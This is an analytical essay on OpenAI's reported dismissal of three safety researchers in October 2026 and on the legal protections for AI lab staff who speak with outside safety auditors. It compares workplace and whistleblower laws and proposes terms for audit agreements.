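Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also METR's technical contact, and his job was probably the closest so far to that of a staff representative. The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

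### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In a statement on 9 October, it said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

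OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke or what information was involved. Its silence doesn't show that its case is weak, because employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, and the details here may be confidential.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. In it, they deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required and leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. Their cases otherwise have little in common.

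Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was dismissing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and he made every effort to follow those policies as they were at the time. OpenAI has not confirmed that reason, and it did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

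Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The letter states that he worked with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By this account, he still shared company material, so the dispute may be about whether he removed enough sensitive detail.

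Wang's case has no obvious connection with auditors. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's public statements don't distinguish her conduct from that of the other two.

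Koch, who runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for sharing it. The accusation could be true of Korbak and Balesni if they have described the company's reasons accurately, but it doesn't fit Wang. Korbak may also have broken a written rule while sincerely trying to do his job. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was still writing some of them. The dated policies and Korbak's messages to METR would probably settle the question, but neither is public.

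### When nobody knows what is allowed

OpenAI's remaining staff know that METR's official contact lost his job and that he blames the way he talked to METR, but they don't know which message caused the trouble, if any did. If he disclosed something he plainly should have kept secret, they can go on talking to auditors as before, but if he was merely too frank, they should say much less. Whichever side is right, staff who can't tell which it was will probably say less.

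Suppose an engineer has $1 million of unvested shares, which they will receive only if they stay at the company. They think there is a 3% chance that an honest conversation with an auditor will get them dismissed. The expected loss is:

0.03 × $1 million = $30,000

The engineer gains nothing personally by talking. If a written rule clearly permits discussing the subject and reduces the perceived risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $1,000. Writing that rule would cost the lab very little.

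The three researchers say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and people who have just lost their jobs may overestimate it. But the researchers are right to ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved-contact lists in its later pilot help a little, since someone on Apollo Research's list knows they may talk to Apollo. But a list of names doesn't specify what they may discuss, and Korbak was already an official contact.

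### What workplace law offers

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers from dismissing or otherwise discriminating against employees for using their rights under the Act. Accompanying an inspector is one of those rights, so a worker who does so is protected without having to show that they reported a real hazard or a broken rule.

Whistleblower laws usually protect only certain disclosures, such as reports of a crime or a serious danger. Much of what a staff representative would tell an auditor is more mundane, such as that a figure leaves out one cluster of computers or that a document is six months out of date. A law modelled on section 11(c) would protect these remarks, but an ordinary whistleblower law might not.

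Section 11(c) has a weak enforcement process. An employee has only 30 days after the retaliation to complain to OSHA, which then investigates. Only the Labor Department can sue the employer under section 11(c). If it decides not to, the employee may have another option under state law.

If section 11(c) had applied to a dismissal on 1 October, the 30-day deadline would have been 31 October. On that day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Thirty days is even less adequate when retaliation is subtle, because a researcher whom management leaves off a good project may not find out until the project starts.

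Section 105(c) of the Mine Act gives miners a much stronger position:

| | OSH Act, section 11(c) | Mine Act, section 105(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees | Miners, their representatives and job applicants |
| How long do they have to complain? | 30 days | 60 days |
| What if the government won't bring the case? | The employee can't bring it under this section | The miner can take it to an independent commission |
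| Can they return to work during the case? | Not without a court order | Yes, if the complaint isn't frivolous |

A miner who files a complaint over being fired can return to work before the case is decided. If the Labor Department finds that the complaint was "not frivolously brought", it asks the commission to order immediate reinstatement. The miner doesn't have to show that they will probably win. This stops a mine from silencing a miner for two years by dragging out the lawsuit, but it also means the mine will pay wages to some miners who eventually lose their cases.

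The Mine Act also explicitly protects miners' representatives, while section 11(c) refers to employees. If lab staff chose an outside expert to represent them, wording like that of section 11(c) could leave the expert unprotected.

GAO reported in 2009 that whistleblowers had a favourable outcome in only about 21% of the complaints that OSHA closed in the 2007 financial year, nearly always through a settlement. Many complaints may have been weak, so this doesn't prove that OSHA fails people with good cases. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated in 2010 that about 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations missed at least one essential element. This is more worrying, because an investigator who doesn't interview the right witnesses can't tell strong complaints from weak ones. Both findings are old, and both combine section 11(c) with other laws that OSHA enforces.

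Some workers lose retaliation cases because a legal definition excludes them. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later amended the law. Lab staff who speak to auditors could lose in a similar way if the law doesn't cover disclosures to auditors.

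### Telling a private auditor

A protected disclosure is a communication for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. Section 11(c) doesn't make a conversation with METR about a dangerous model protected, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act gives nobody a right to have one. Other rules come closer:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Which staff? | Does it protect telling a private auditor? |
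|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | All employees in California | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Those responsible for serious safety risks | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Not expressly |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and applies to the AI Act | Workers in the EU, very broadly defined | Only if the company has appointed the auditor to receive reports |

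LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains that section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency or inside the company. An auditor such as METR is neither a government agency nor part of the company, and many dangerous things an AI lab might do are legal.

SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Since January 2026, it has protected staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the lab has broken no law. But as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out, the danger must result from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects staff who report breaches of its own safety rules. Staff may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority,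 a supervisor, or a colleague covered by the law who has authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the law doesn't list outside auditors.

The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Korbak would probably have qualified, but an engineer who runs the company's computers might not, even if they know a lot about gaps in monitoring.

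The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appeared to have become law by early December. The original bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

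Under the bill, staff could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would only need to reasonably believe they were right. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words about an appropriate response, because a company could call almost any response appropriate. If an engineer reported that monitoring was off, for example, the lab could argue that it had already responded appropriately by opening a ticket to fix it.

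The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, and "another individual working for the employer" who can investigate or stop the problem. A lawyer might argue that a consulting firm paid to audit the lab is working for it. That argument would be much harder to make for METR, which took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic and would surely deny that it worked for the company. Staff could therefore have less protection when they talk to a more independent auditor. Congress could avoid this by adding outside auditors to the list of recipients.

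Gitau and colleagues also worry about the auditors, who often have no employment contract with the lab. They suggest protecting anyone whom a written agreement gives access to a non-public AI system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. These changes would help a METR researcher who reported OpenAI to a regulator, but not an OpenAI employee who talked to METR.

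A representative may have more protection when openly contradicting a manager than when speaking to the auditor alone, because both SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to a supervisor. If the representative's supervisor is at the briefing, correcting a false claim aloud might count as such a report. But the claim would have to concern a serious danger or a violation, and the lab could still say that it objected to the auditor hearing the correction.

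Under Grassley's bill, staff who told a government evaluator about a serious danger would have a much better claim to protection than staff who told a private auditor. The SAFE AI Act, another bill now in Congress, would put government evaluators inside labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). For now, the government is relying on outside firms. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so many more employees may soon be talking to auditors without federal protection.

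The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and people who help them report. They can report inside the company or to the authorities, and can go public in limited cases, such as imminent danger. If the company then harms them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

Telling a private auditor would not normally count as reporting under the directive. But the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to receive internal reports, and its preamble gives auditors and employees' representatives as examples. A lab could therefore appoint its auditor, or even the staff representative, and telling them about a breach would then count as an internal report. This would help staff in Paris or Dublin, but many of the people who train frontier models work in California, outside the EU. The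 role could also compromise an auditor who then had to assess how well the lab handled reports.

### What a representative would need

Until the law changes, a lab would have to promise protection in a written agreement, which staff should be able to enforce themselves.

The agreement should begin with a list of permitted subjects, which could include safety tests, monitoring, incidents, the accuracy of management's claims, and the names of relevant records. A second list would cover prohibited material, such as model weights, passwords and other people's medical details. For anything on neither list, the representative could ask a named person at the lab, and would have permission if that person did not reply within one working day. The lab can let staff share a fairly wide range of information with an auditor because redaction and attestation still give it control over what the public reads.

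Representatives will make mistakes even with a good list. Wang's case did not involve an audit, but if her account is accurate, it shows how an honest person can open the wrong email. A lab that dismisses people after they report their own mistakes teaches other staff to hide theirs. The agreement should therefore bar the lab from punishing a representative who accidentally discloses something to the auditor and promptly reports it. The auditor already has a duty of confidentiality and can delete the file.

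Deliberate retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. A presumption of retaliation would require the company to produce its evidence.

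California's SB 497 presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activities. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal bill. For an audit, 90 days from the conversation with the auditor would be too short, because managers may not learn what someone said until they read the report. METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August, so a 90-day period starting that day would have ended on 10 November, only days after METR published its assessment. A better period would run from the first conversation until 12 months after publication, long enough to include the next round of bonuses and promotions.

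Someone outside the company should decide whether the lab has overcome this presumption. OpenAI investigated the three employees itself and dismissed them on its own findings. The employees then wrote to OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, but not as part of an independent appeal. An arbitrator acceptable to both staff and management could read confidential evidence and could be required to decide within 60 days. Staff should also keep the right to go to court. Compulsory arbitration has often helped employers keep disputes quiet, and the federal bill would bar employers from requiring it before a whistleblower seeks relief.

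While the arbitrator decides, the representative should stay on the payroll. Under the Mine Act, the worker goes back to the job in the meantime, but no lab will want to restore system access to someone it suspects of leaking secrets. The lab could instead continue the representative's salary and share vesting while they stay at home, and let the staff choose a replacement immediately. Without a replacement, a lab could remove an awkward representative for the rest of the audit just by paying two months' salary. Staying on the payroll would also help people on work visas, who might otherwise have to leave the country before winning their case.

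Shares matter as much as salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The federal bill provides for twice the back pay owed but doesn't mention shares. A dismissed engineer who quickly finds another job at the same salary may have almost no lost wages to double. But if equity made up half of the $557,000, the engineer would still lose almost $280,000 a year in shares, and more if their price rises.

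Even shares that an employee has already earned can be at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Staff at private companies often also depend on company-organised share sales, so an agreement should stop the lab from excluding a representative from them.

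Finally, the lab should put the permission to talk to auditors in its non-disclosure agreements, where staff will see it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the US Government Accountability Office that broad agreements deter employees from speaking even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, punishes companies for agreements that impede staff from contacting it, even if no one has tried to make contact. One such case in the 2024 financial year led to an $18 million penalty. No equivalent rule protects conversations with AI auditors.

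### When a representative leaks

Labs can fairly object that they must still be able to punish real leaks. OpenAI said its work requires "a high degree of trust", and a representative who attends briefings will learn secrets that few colleagues know. An employee who expected to lose their job might stand for election as a representative to make dismissal harder. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that SB 53 doesn't go far enough, but accepts that lawmakers must also consider companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets.

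Suppose a representative tells the auditor in August that an unreleased model failed a safety test. Management is annoyed but does nothing. In September, the representative sends a friend at a rival lab briefing slides that describe how the company trained the model. The company finds out in October and dismisses the representative.

The presumption of retaliation applies because the dismissal came during the protected period. To rebut it, the lab shows the arbitrator the email with the slides attached and records showing that it dismissed two other employees for similar leaks. That should be enough. The August conversation was permitted, but it doesn't protect the representative for what they did in September. If the case takes 60 days, continuing the representative's pay and share vesting at $557,000 a year costs the lab about $92,000. Paying this to someone who leaked secrets is frustrating,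 but a frontier lab can afford it.

The result might be different if the two other employees had received only a warning. The lab would then have to explain why it treated the representative more harshly. It might have a good reason, such as that the other employees' slides contained nothing important. Otherwise, the arbitrator should conclude that the August conversation influenced the decision and replace the dismissal with a warning.

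Changing what the representative disclosed, or to whom, also changes the answer:

| What the representative does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Attaches the wrong file to an email to the auditor and reports it that day | No punishment, and the auditor deletes the file |
| Deliberately gives the auditor material from the banned list | Discipline, probably less severe than for a leak to a rival |
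| Sells the slides | Dismissal, and perhaps a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Gives a journalist evidence of an imminent danger after managers and regulators have ignored it | The audit agreement gives no protection, so the outcome depends on whistleblower law |

Disclosure to a journalist is the hardest case. EU law might protect the representative, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. That would be a reasonable change to whistleblower law, but a lab is unlikely to accept it in an audit agreement, and the representative can do most of the job without that protection.

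Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to show an arbitrator which written rule Korbak broke and when it took effect, though he might still have lost his job.
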